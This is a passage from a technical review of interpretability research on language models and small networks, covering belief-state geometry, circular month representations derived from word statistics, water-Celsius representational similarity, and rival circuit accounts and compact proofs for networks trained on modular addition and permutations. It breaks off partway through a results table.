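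One way around this is to give a real language model data from a known source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open language models with sequences of 20,000 letters, each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Most of these processes were designed for the study, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. The language models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes fitted on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions predicted the correct beliefs at the other 4,000, with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. Scores for shuffled beliefs were very low. The largest model has 4,096 activations at each position, so a probe could fit 1,000 positions even if the activations did not encode the beliefs, and only the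 held-out scores count as evidence.

A high score still doesn't require long-range tracking. Balcells and colleagues also tested sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it, and their probes did surprisingly well on these too for three of the four families of processes. However, the extra accuracy on the full processes tended to be larger where the theory predicted it would be. For Mess3, the probes could not separate beliefs from forecasts, as we would expect. In two other families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token forecasts did, so the activations contained information beyond the forecast.

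When Balcells and colleagues inserted a different belief at the last ten positions, the models' forecasts moved to match it, while a randomly chosen belief did not have this effect. But a belief includes the next-token forecast, so the change might have worked through the forecast alone. To test this, they changed beliefs in ways that left the forecast the same. They could still detect the change in later layers, but did not establish that it affected later predictions. The results were also weaker for the smallest model. The study supports the claim that language models can build this kind of geometry for an artificial process in a prompt, but it doesn't show which hidden states, if any, they track in ordinary text.

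Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such states in ordinary text. He grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models, and searched for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent (a simplex). A group might fill a triangle only because each feature covers its own region. He therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the next token better than the group's best single feature. Of 13 promising groups, 5 passed in at least one of two conditions, while none of 3 groups made from randomly assigned features did. (One table caption says that a random group passed, but the figures in the table show none.)

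Levinson calls this contrast his central result, but three random groups are too few to make it strong evidence. Even if passing were unrelated to whether a group was real or random, all five passes would fall among the 13 real groups about 29% of the time. His steering experiments were less clear. The best real group, which seems to distinguish first-person from third-person text, scored 0.42, and the best random group scored 0.36. He could not reliably name a meaning for the group with the most consistent predictive advantage. Levinson says the findings do not confirm that the model tracks beliefs, because no dataset gives the correct belief at each point in a natural text.

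A third approach assumes only something general about the source. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, assume that text has hidden variables at more than one level, such as one for a whole document and others for its sections. A good predictor then has to combine evidence about the document from separate sections. From this and some assumptions about training, they derive three phenomena that researchers had already found in language models:

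- induction heads, which help to continue repeated patterns;
- function vectors, which are activations that summarise a task from examples in the prompt;
- the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a network compensate when an earlier part is ablated.

Rohweder and colleagues knew about all three phenomena before deriving them, so the derivation explains them rather than predicting them. The experiments that followed tested the derivation. Small transformers trained on two-level data showed the phenomena more strongly than transformers trained on data with similar surface statistics but no top level. In larger models, the phenomena appeared after training on an artificial hierarchical grammar and after training on natural text (OLMo-1B), but not after training on text in which each token was generated from only a short run of preceding tokens.

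These predictions are much looser than the ones for Mess3. They concern whether a phenomenon appears and how strong it is, whereas the Mess3 theory gives the coordinates of every point. To predict coordinates for natural text, researchers have to start from something they can measure in the text, such as how often words occur together.

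## How related concepts are arranged in language models

Language models arrange the months in a rough circle, as Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the circle from how often words occur together. As with the belief-state geometries, researchers can predict the shape from the data before looking at the network, but this derivation needs only co-occurrence counts, not a full model of the source. Other researchers guess from meaning that two sets of concepts, such as words for water and temperatures in Celsius, have matching arrangements, and then measure how closely they match.

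### From word counts to a circle

The derivation concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words appear near each other. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words *i* and *j* close together, and let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be their separate probabilities. The association between the two words is

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ),

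which is positive when they occur together more often than chance would produce. Earlier work had shown that the trained vectors approximately encode the eigenvectors of *M* with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor.

Now suppose that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Number the months from 0 to 11 and write *c*(*d*) for the association between months *d* apart, counting December and January as neighbours. Each row of the 12-by-12 matrix is then the previous row shifted along by one place. Multiply the matrix by the list whose entry for month *j* is cos(2π*kj*/12), where *k* is a whole number. The result for month *i* is

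Σ *c*(*d*) cos(2π*k*(*i* + *d*)/12), summed over the 12 values of *d*.

When we expand the cosine, the sine terms cancel because *c* is the same *d* months forwards and *d* months backwards. This leaves

*λ*ₖ cos(2π*ki*/12), where *λ*ₖ = Σ *c*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12).

The matrix has only rescaled the list, so the cosine list is an eigenvector. The matching sine list is another, with the same eigenvalue. The principal components of the months' vectors are these lists multiplied by the square roots of their eigenvalues, so the pair with *k* = 1 puts month *j* at

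√(*λ*₁/6) × (cos(2π*j*/12), sin(2π*j*/12)).

These are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order.

Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that a plot of the first two components will show the calendar circle. It does so only if *λ*₁ is the largest eigenvalue after the average has been subtracted. Other pairs arrange the months differently. The pair with *k* = 2 goes round twice a year and puts January on top of July, and the pair with *k* = 5 makes a circle with January next to June. *λ*₁ is the largest if association falls exponentially with distance, which is close to what Karkada and colleagues measured in English Wikipedia. For example, if the association halves with each month of separation (adding up every way round the year), *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and *λ*₃ are in the ratio 1.95 : 1 : 0.6.

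### Predictions beyond the circle

The components with smaller eigenvalues bend the circle into further dimensions. If *x* = cos *θ* and *y* = sin *θ*, the next component is *z* = cos 2*θ* = *x*² − *y*², so the curve lies on a saddle. Earlier researchers had reported this saddle shape for the months, so the theory explains a known result.

Karkada and colleagues present two predictions as new. The first is that plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure made by plotting one sine wave against another. They worked out the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves for the 365 dates of the calendar and for historical years, which do not form a cycle and therefore have different frequencies. The second is that when a linear probe reads a year from the first *r* components of its vector, the probe's squared error should fall roughly in proportion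 to 1/*r*, because each extra wave adds finer detail.

Both predictions held in word embeddings made from Wikipedia. To check the second, Karkada and colleagues trained probes on 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 and tested them on another 60. The prediction is about the best possible fit, so it should be compared with the training error. With 60 components, the probe could fit its 60 training years perfectly, but its error on the other years rose sharply.

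The researchers computed the word embeddings directly from the matrix *M*, so the agreement shows that Wikipedia has roughly the assumed symmetry but is little evidence of what a network learns. A language model is a harder test because it trains on much more than pairs of words. In the small Gemma 2 2B model, the months formed the predicted loop and the years the predicted curve. The main patterns across 48 US states also resembled those of a model in which association depends only on distance. But other researchers had already found circles, curved timelines and readable coordinates in language models, and Karkada and colleagues tested the two new predictions only on word embeddings.

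The misfits are informative because most have an identifiable cause. "May" sits off the circle in word embeddings because it is also a verb, and it moves back towards the circle in Gemma when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The curves for years have kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia contains so much text about them. In Gemma, years that share their last digits have similar activations because each digit is a separate token. The theory gets the relative sizes of the waves right but usually gets their absolute size wrong. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to negative eigenvalues in the real matrix, which the simplest version of the theory assumes are absent. Each month's association with itself also doesn't fit the exponential curve, but this shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

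A further experiment showed that the 12-by-12 matrix can't be the whole cause of the circle. Karkada and colleagues set every association between two months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and recomputed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the months' positions can be recovered from their relations to other words. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore comes from the effect of time of year on words throughout the vocabulary, which makes it more robust than the simple derivation suggests.

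### Water and Celsius

Word counts predict the arrangement of one set of concepts at a time. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked whether two distant sets are arranged alike. They started from second-order isomorphism, an idea that the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed in 1970. It holds that the relations among mental representations should match the relations among the things they represent. For example, the representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, but it need not itself be square. Neuroscientists turned this idea into representational similarity analysis, which measures the distances between items within each of two systems and checks whether the two sets of distances agree.

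The main comparison uses 18 expressions for water, such as "ice", "sleet", "fog" and "boiling water", and temperatures from −20 to 110 °C. It has five steps:

1. Make a steering vector for each concept. This is the average activation on texts that express the concept minus the average on texts that do not, scaled to length 1. Adding such a vector to the activations during generation should make the model write about the concept.
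2. Assign each water expression a temperature, such as 1 °C for "icy water" and 100 °C for "boiling water".
3. Subtract one vector from another to get a "move", such as icy water → boiling water. The corresponding Celsius move is 1 → 100. There are 49 moves on each side.
4. Within each domain, calculate the distance between every pair of moves as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This gives two matrices of 1,176 distances.
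5. Rank the distances in each matrix and correlate the ranks.

The method never compares a water vector with a Celsius vector or fits a map, so it avoids the problem of a probe with too many adjustable parameters. The water texts contained no numerical temperatures, and the Celsius texts didn't mention water.

The correlation was 0.62 at layer 10 of gemma-2-2b-it, a version of Gemma tuned to follow instructions. To find out what correlation wrong pairings would give, Cowley and colleagues shuffled the temperatures among the water expressions 5,000 times and rebuilt the moves each time. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.31, and 95% of them were below about 0.41. The *p*-value was at most 0.0002, the smallest possible with 5,000 shuffles.

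Meaningless labels still produce a correlation of 0.31 because some moves share an endpoint. Suppose *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The moves *b* − *a* and *c* − *a* have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain −*a*, while *b* − *a* and *d* − *c* have a cosine of 0. The same is true in any other domain, so the two matrices partly agree even if the concepts are unrelated, and shuffling the labels preserves this agreement. When Cowley and colleagues compared the vectors themselves instead of the moves, the shuffled correlations centred on zero, and the correlation with the unshuffled labels at layer 10 was 0.33.

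The mean cosine between a water move and its Celsius counterpart was only 0.07, so the two domains do not mainly share a "warmer" direction. A sparse autoencoder would have missed the relation, since "boiling water" and 100 °C had none of their 20 strongest features in common. The correlation was above its null at all nine layers tested, and also in two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen3. The Celsius vectors were often poor. At layer 10, only 40% scored above 0.5 out of 2 for steering the model's output. But removing the concepts with the weakest vectors did not change the result.

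Another limitation of the null is that shuffling destroys the order of the temperatures, so a correlation above it could mean only that both domains run smoothly from low to high. Any two graded scales might then match, even if their meanings are unrelated. Comparing the water expressions with an unrelated scale, such as words from "trivial" to "momentous", would test this, but Cowley and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

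### Metaphors and professions

The same method gave mixed results for analogies. Cowley and colleagues tested three metaphors, using the literal sense of each word, so "attack" meant an armed assault. They also compared five professions role by role, for example matching doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm. The table shows at how many of the four layers each metaphor beat its null, and how many of the ten profession pairs beat theirs.

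| Analogy | Example | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance is size | tiny, negligible | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Argument is war | attack, criticise | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ideas are food | digest, comprehend | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Professions | doctor, lawyer | 2 of 10 | 2–3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The war metaphor is the best evidence that the match goes beyond order, because its words do not form a scale. Its result held in Gemma when the researchers dropped the 30% of pairs with the weakest steering vectors. Size and importance are graded, so they face the same objection as temperature. The researchers also told the language model that wrote the texts which words were next to each other on the scale, so that it would keep them distinct, and this may have helped create the order. The result for the food metaphor is fragile, because at layer 10 of Gemma it stopped being significant when the researchers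 removed a single pair, "swallow" and "accept", whose vectors had failed to steer the model.

Only two of the ten pairs of professions passed. If the tests were independent, at least two would pass by chance about 9% of the time. Only medicine and dentistry, which are closely related fields, would still pass after a correction for ten tests. A high raw correlation means little here because, with only six roles, shared endpoints account for so much of the pattern that wrong pairings score almost as well. Law and real estate, for example, had a correlation of 0.81, much higher than that of water and Celsius, but a *p*-value of 0.47. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are too similar to one another for the method to isolate their shared roles. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

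Comparing moves, rather than the vectors themselves, also mattered. Direct comparison of the vectors detected temperature and size but missed both the war and food metaphors in Gemma. Cowley and colleagues explain that subtracting one vector from another removes the meaning the two concepts share and isolates the relation of interest. The metaphors also share more direction than the water result suggests. For size and importance at layer 10, matching moves had a mean cosine of 0.23, about twice the 95th percentile for shuffled pairings.

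In every case the researchers chose the correspondence themselves, because trying all the pairings would have taken too much computation. The war metaphor has 11 pairs, which can be matched in about 40 million ways. A pairing that fits better than 99.9% of the alternatives could still fit worse than about 40,000 of them. The test can therefore show that a sensible pairing fits the model's geometry much better than a typical random one, but not that it fits best.

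Cowley and colleagues also speculate about why the activations for a concept such as historical years often curve through more dimensions than a simple timeline needs. They suggest that each domain has to remain easy to compare with many others, and that these overlapping demands cause the curvature. They did not test this hypothesis. They measured agreement between pairs of domains, not curvature, and did not check whether domains with more relations are more curved. Karkada and colleagues had already explained the curvature for months and years without reference to distant domains, since the higher waves follow from the statistics of time alone. Both explanations could be true. To support the newer one, researchers would need to find curvature that can be predicted from a domain's relations to other domains but not from its own statistics.

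### Whether the model uses the arrangement

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months but does not answer "What month is six months after August?" by rotating it half a turn. They confirmed that the circle is present at the word "August", then used distributed alignment search, with linear maps, to find where the model combines the month with the number. This happens at layer 18, at the last token of the question, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

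To answer questions about months, the model apparently adds ordinary numbers and then converts the total to a month. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the layer 18 activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", which is the 14th month counting from January. When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14 (or sometimes 114) and never answered with a month. Month questions whose sums were 9 and 21 also produced different numbers, even though both sums correspond to September. If the model had rotated around a circle of twelve months instead, that difference would have been lost.

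The circle might still have a role in getting the number 8 from "August" or in turning 14 into "February", a conversion that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse. They also studied only one model and only questions that add time, so models might handle questions about the gap between two months differently. But their result shows that we can't infer how a model calculates from the shape of its representation alone.

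Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account of why a structure can be present and have little effect. They consider a push along a direction *v* in the activations and ask how much it raises the probability of words that express a concept. For a small push,

change in probability ≈ σ(*Jv*) × σ(*r*) × corr(*r*, *Jv*).

Here *Jv* lists how much the push changes the model's score for each token, and *r* is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three factors have plain meanings:

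- Capacity, σ(*Jv*), is how much the push affects the output at all.
- Responsiveness, σ(*r*), is how much room the context leaves for the concept. If the concept's tokens have a total probability *q*, it equals √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 0.5 when *q* is 50% and 0.01 when *q* is 0.01%.
- Alignment, corr(*r*, *Jv*), is whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

Across four language models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of an intervention by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, pushing along a concept's own direction could make the concept less likely. The formula already implies that a small factor gives a small effect, so these results are useful because they show that the formula remains a good guide for interventions of realistic size.

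The best direction for promoting a concept also changed between contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from one context had at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction in another. Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to the 128 directions with the most capacity. These probes detected concepts slightly less accurately (a median of 90.4%, down from 93.8%), but steering with them worked 17% to 118% better, depending on the model. Ordinary probes evidently relied partly on directions that the rest of the network hardly responds to.

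Shafran and Geva tested single directions, so their results don't carry over directly to circles or matched domains, but they are a reason for caution about the water result. Each of Cowley and colleagues' vectors is an average over many texts, and the model may not use an arrangement of averages when it processes a particular sentence. Cowley and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses the relation. A researcher could test this by fitting a simple map from water vectors to Celsius vectors on some of the expressions, leaving out "boiling water". The researcher could then map "boiling water" into the Celsius domain, insert the result where the model is about to state a temperature, and check whether its answer is near 100.

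## Rival formal accounts of networks that learn arithmetic

"What month is six months after August?" is a problem in modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value *p*, as the hours do on a clock. With *p* = 12, 8 + 6 = 2. Llama apparently answers the question with ordinary addition, but many small networks trained only on modular addition do use circles. These networks are useful for comparing explanations because researchers can run them on every possible input. Since 2023, researchers have published several exact accounts of how these networks work, and others have corrected or narrowed most of them.

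### Addition with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon answered those correctly, but needed about 10,000 passes through the data before it began to get the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The algorithm they found in the finished network has three steps:

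1. Turn each input *a* into cos(2π*ka*/*p*) and sin(2π*ka*/*p*), which together give a point on a circle. The whole number *k* is a frequency, and the network uses several.
2. Combine the two inputs with the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and its counterpart for sines. This gives the cosine and sine of 2π*k*(*a* + *b*)/*p*.
3. Score each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*) over the frequencies.

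Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo *p*. Take *p* = 7 and the problem 3 + 5, where the answer is 1:

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with *k* = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Wave with *k* = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

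One wave is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but adding a second increases its margin over the next-highest answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Using more waves matters when *p* is large, because with *p* = 113 a single wave gives a margin of only 0.0015.

The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one at each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores (113 possible answers for each of 113 × 113 pairs). Nanda and colleagues fitted only five weights, so their fit avoids the probe's problem of having too many adjustable numbers.

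The ablations support the same account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the network's loss, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Under this account, only ten directions in the last hidden layer should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing.

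Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the trained network. Their account specifies the form of the scores but not which frequencies a particular network will learn.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock. They also found a second algorithm, the pizza, in networks that put their inputs on the same kind of circle, so a researcher could not tell the two apart from a plot of the circle alone.

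The clock has to multiply one input's cosine by the other's. Attention can do this, because it uses one input to decide how much weight to give another. The pizza needs no multiplication. It takes the midpoint of the two inputs' points on the circle, which is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*.

The line through the centre on which the midpoint lies depends only on the sum of the inputs, so it determines the answer. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on their difference. The two algorithms therefore produce different scores:

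- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 2 + 6 and 1 + 7 all equal 8. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. The pizza algorithm fails on 1 + 7 because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. A network can compensate by using several circles that fail on different pairs.

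This difference can be used to tell the algorithms apart. Zhong and colleagues took the correct answer's score for every pair of inputs and grouped the pairs by their difference *a* − *b*. They divided the average standard deviation of the score within these groups by its standard deviation over all pairs, and called the ratio distance irrelevance. The ratio would be 0 for a network that implemented the pizza algorithm perfectly. It was 0.85 for a transformer with normal attention and 0.17 for one whose attention they had fixed at a constant.

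They also reduced each network to one circle at a time. The constant-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular differences, as the pizza formula predicts, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. For each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained 75% even though it describes the wrong algorithm. A seemingly good fit is therefore weak evidence for a formula until a rival has been tested.

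Zhong and colleagues found that networks shifted from pizza to clock as attention was made stronger, and some may have combined the two. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had clearly circular inputs. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves, which the researchers left for later study.

Networks that multiply modulo *p* seemed to be different again. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that they use all frequencies about equally. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, the frequencies appeared this way because the networks had been analysed with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. We can therefore replace each number except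 0 with its exponent and add instead of multiplying. For example, 2 × 4 becomes 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶, which is 1. In the paper's analysis, only a few frequencies remained once the numbers were ordered by exponent.

### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them, in which every combination can be undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where *ab* means "do *b*, then *a*" and the order matters. Two teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer, to predict *ab* from *a* and *b*, but reached different conclusions about how it worked.

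Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the waves using representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(*a*) to every element *a* of a group so that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). Irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones, take the place of frequencies. In the network they examined most closely, two irreducible representations mattered. The sign representation assigns 1 to a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4-by-4 matrices.

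On this account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*abc*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*. The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), so the clock is a special case.

The sign and standard traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(*ab*) almost exactly from the hidden activations. Removing the standard part of ρ(*ab*) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

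In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except for the sign. They proposed that its neurons detect which coset the answer belongs to. A typical coset here is the set of all rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

If *b* moves the object in place 5 to place *m*, and *a* moves the object in place *n* to place 1, then *ab* moves the object in place 5 to place 1 exactly when *m* = *n*. If the five places are assigned the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, a neuron can subtract the value for *m* from the value for *n*, and the result is zero exactly when *m* = *n*. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and their results together identify *ab*.

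The networks used ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative sum, so a single neuron outputs zero for both a match and a negative sum. Adding a second neuron with the signs reversed solves this, because the two outputs add up to the sum's absolute value. Stander and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the absolute value throughout the network, and the loss fell. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as the coset account predicts.

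| Finding | Representation account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores follow the traces | Predicted | Also explained |
| Ablating the relevant weights destroys performance | Predicted | Also expected |
| A neuron's input from each element takes a few separate values, one per coset | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Loss falls when absolute value replaces ReLU | Not predicted | Predicted |
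| The network multiplies matrices | Predicted | Not needed |

The output scores cannot show whether a network multiplies matrices or counts shared cosets. For the standard representation, the trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹) is one less than the number of objects that *ab* and *c* move to the same place, so both methods rank the answers the same way.

The recovered matrices are also weaker evidence of matrix multiplication than they appear. We can write any rearrangement of five objects as a 5-by-5 grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever an object moves from a given place to another. The standard representation is this grid with one constant direction removed. A network that has determined which of the 25 cosets contain *ab* has therefore computed ρ(*ab*), even if it never multiplied two matrices.

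### What both accounts left out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had required a neuron's two inputs to cancel when the answer lies in the coset, but many choices of values satisfy that requirement, including some that would make a poor network. They had also left the output weights loosely specified.

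The missing structure is a small set of vectors that the matrices shuffle among themselves. For the standard representation there are five, evenly spaced in four dimensions like the corners of a tetrahedron with one extra dimension. The network has a neuron (or several that act as one) for each ordered pair of these vectors, 25 in all. Their combined score for an answer *c* is

score(*c*) = −Σ [*u* · ρ(*a*⁻¹*cb*⁻¹)*v*] × max(0, *q* · (*u* − *v*)),

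where the sum runs over all pairs of vectors *u* and *v* in the set, and *q* is a vector that stays the same for every pair.

The correct *c* always scores highest, as long as *q* has a different product with each of the five vectors. If the vectors have length 1, the product of each vector with itself is 1 and its product with any other is −¼. When *c* = *ab*, *a*⁻¹*cb*⁻¹ is the identity, so ρ leaves *v* unchanged. Pairs with *u* = *v* would lower the score, but max(0, *q* · (*u* − *v*)) is zero for them. All the other pairs have a product of −¼, and the minus sign makes any contribution from them positive. A wrong *c* rearranges the vectors, so some pairs for which the max term is positive now have a product of 1 and lower the score.

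Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have the form this account describes exactly when they satisfy both earlier descriptions. The account also describes how the input weights relate to the output weights and how one neuron relates to the next, which the earlier ones do not.

It also explains why the networks Chughtai and colleagues trained over 50 random seeds learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same dimension, which had puzzled them. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest set of vectors for the less common representation has ten members, so a full circuit for it needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest sets gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them. Wu and colleagues already knew that order, so the match is not a prediction,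 but anyone can calculate the sizes for a different group before training a network on it.

Theorists have also tried to derive the learned structure from training. According to Wu and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues proved that in networks whose neurons square their inputs, the solution with the largest margin between the right answer and the runner-up must match what Chughtai and colleagues observed. Networks can still vary under this result. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the different circuits and notes that in earlier work, simple one-layer networks learned every available frequency while one-layer transformers learned far fewer. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that a network's starting weights might reveal which representations it will learn, but left this to future work.

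### Explanations that yield a guarantee

Wu and colleagues repeated the coset team's interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, the coset team's results were weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues therefore used a different test, from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024).

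The test turns an explanation into a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The program has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate the margin by which the idealised network's correct answer beats the best wrong one.
3. Calculate the most that the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this margin.
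4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

If the margin is 5 and the differences could reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right on that input. A false explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but cannot raise it above the true accuracy, because step 3 uses the real weights.

Running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding of the network, so an explanation is useful here only if it lets the check use less computation. In the formula above, the inputs and the answer appear only in the combination *a*⁻¹*cb*⁻¹, so the margin is the same for every pair of inputs, and the program can find it by running the idealised network once.

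Wu and colleagues applied the test to 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. Their method took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half, and the average guarantee was 50.4%. The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that in many of them *q* was not constant or some pairs of vectors were missing. All 100 networks fitted both of the earlier descriptions, so evidence of the earlier kind would not have revealed these deviations. Excluding the networks that deviated raises the average guarantee from 50.4% to 91.7%, but the lower figure is fairer because the team looked for deviations after seeing which bounds were poor.

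A bound of zero does not refute an explanation, because the program has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't specify. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic about the coset account than necessary.

Gross and colleagues had developed the method on transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on 151 trained networks. Three of these strategies illustrate the trade-off:

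| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| The network's division into three separate pathways | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| An account of what happens inside the pathways as well | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

Knowing the pathways reduced the computation the proof needs by a factor of about four million and lowered its guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third proof needs 16 times less computation than that, but its guarantee is much weaker because the account of the pathways is only approximately true. For a given amount of computation, a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method because it scores an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But the score also depends on the mathematician's skill. Leaving one bounding technique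 out of the third proof halved its guarantee to 35% with about the same amount of computation.

The method has not been shown to work on large networks. The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identify is noise, small parts of the computation that nobody can explain. Suppose 100 components each contribute an unexplained error of 0.01. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Over many layers, the worst case soon exceeds any margin. A proof also needs an exact definition of success, which is easy to give for "pick the largest number" but not for most of what people ask of a language model.

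### Pass marks fixed before analysis

A simpler safeguard is to decide in advance what will count as success. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. This is a single preprint by an independent researcher, so its findings are provisional. The table gives the results for the network McCann used to build the explanation and for four others trained from different seeds.

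| What has to match | Pass mark | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (average divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174: fail | Three pass, one fails |
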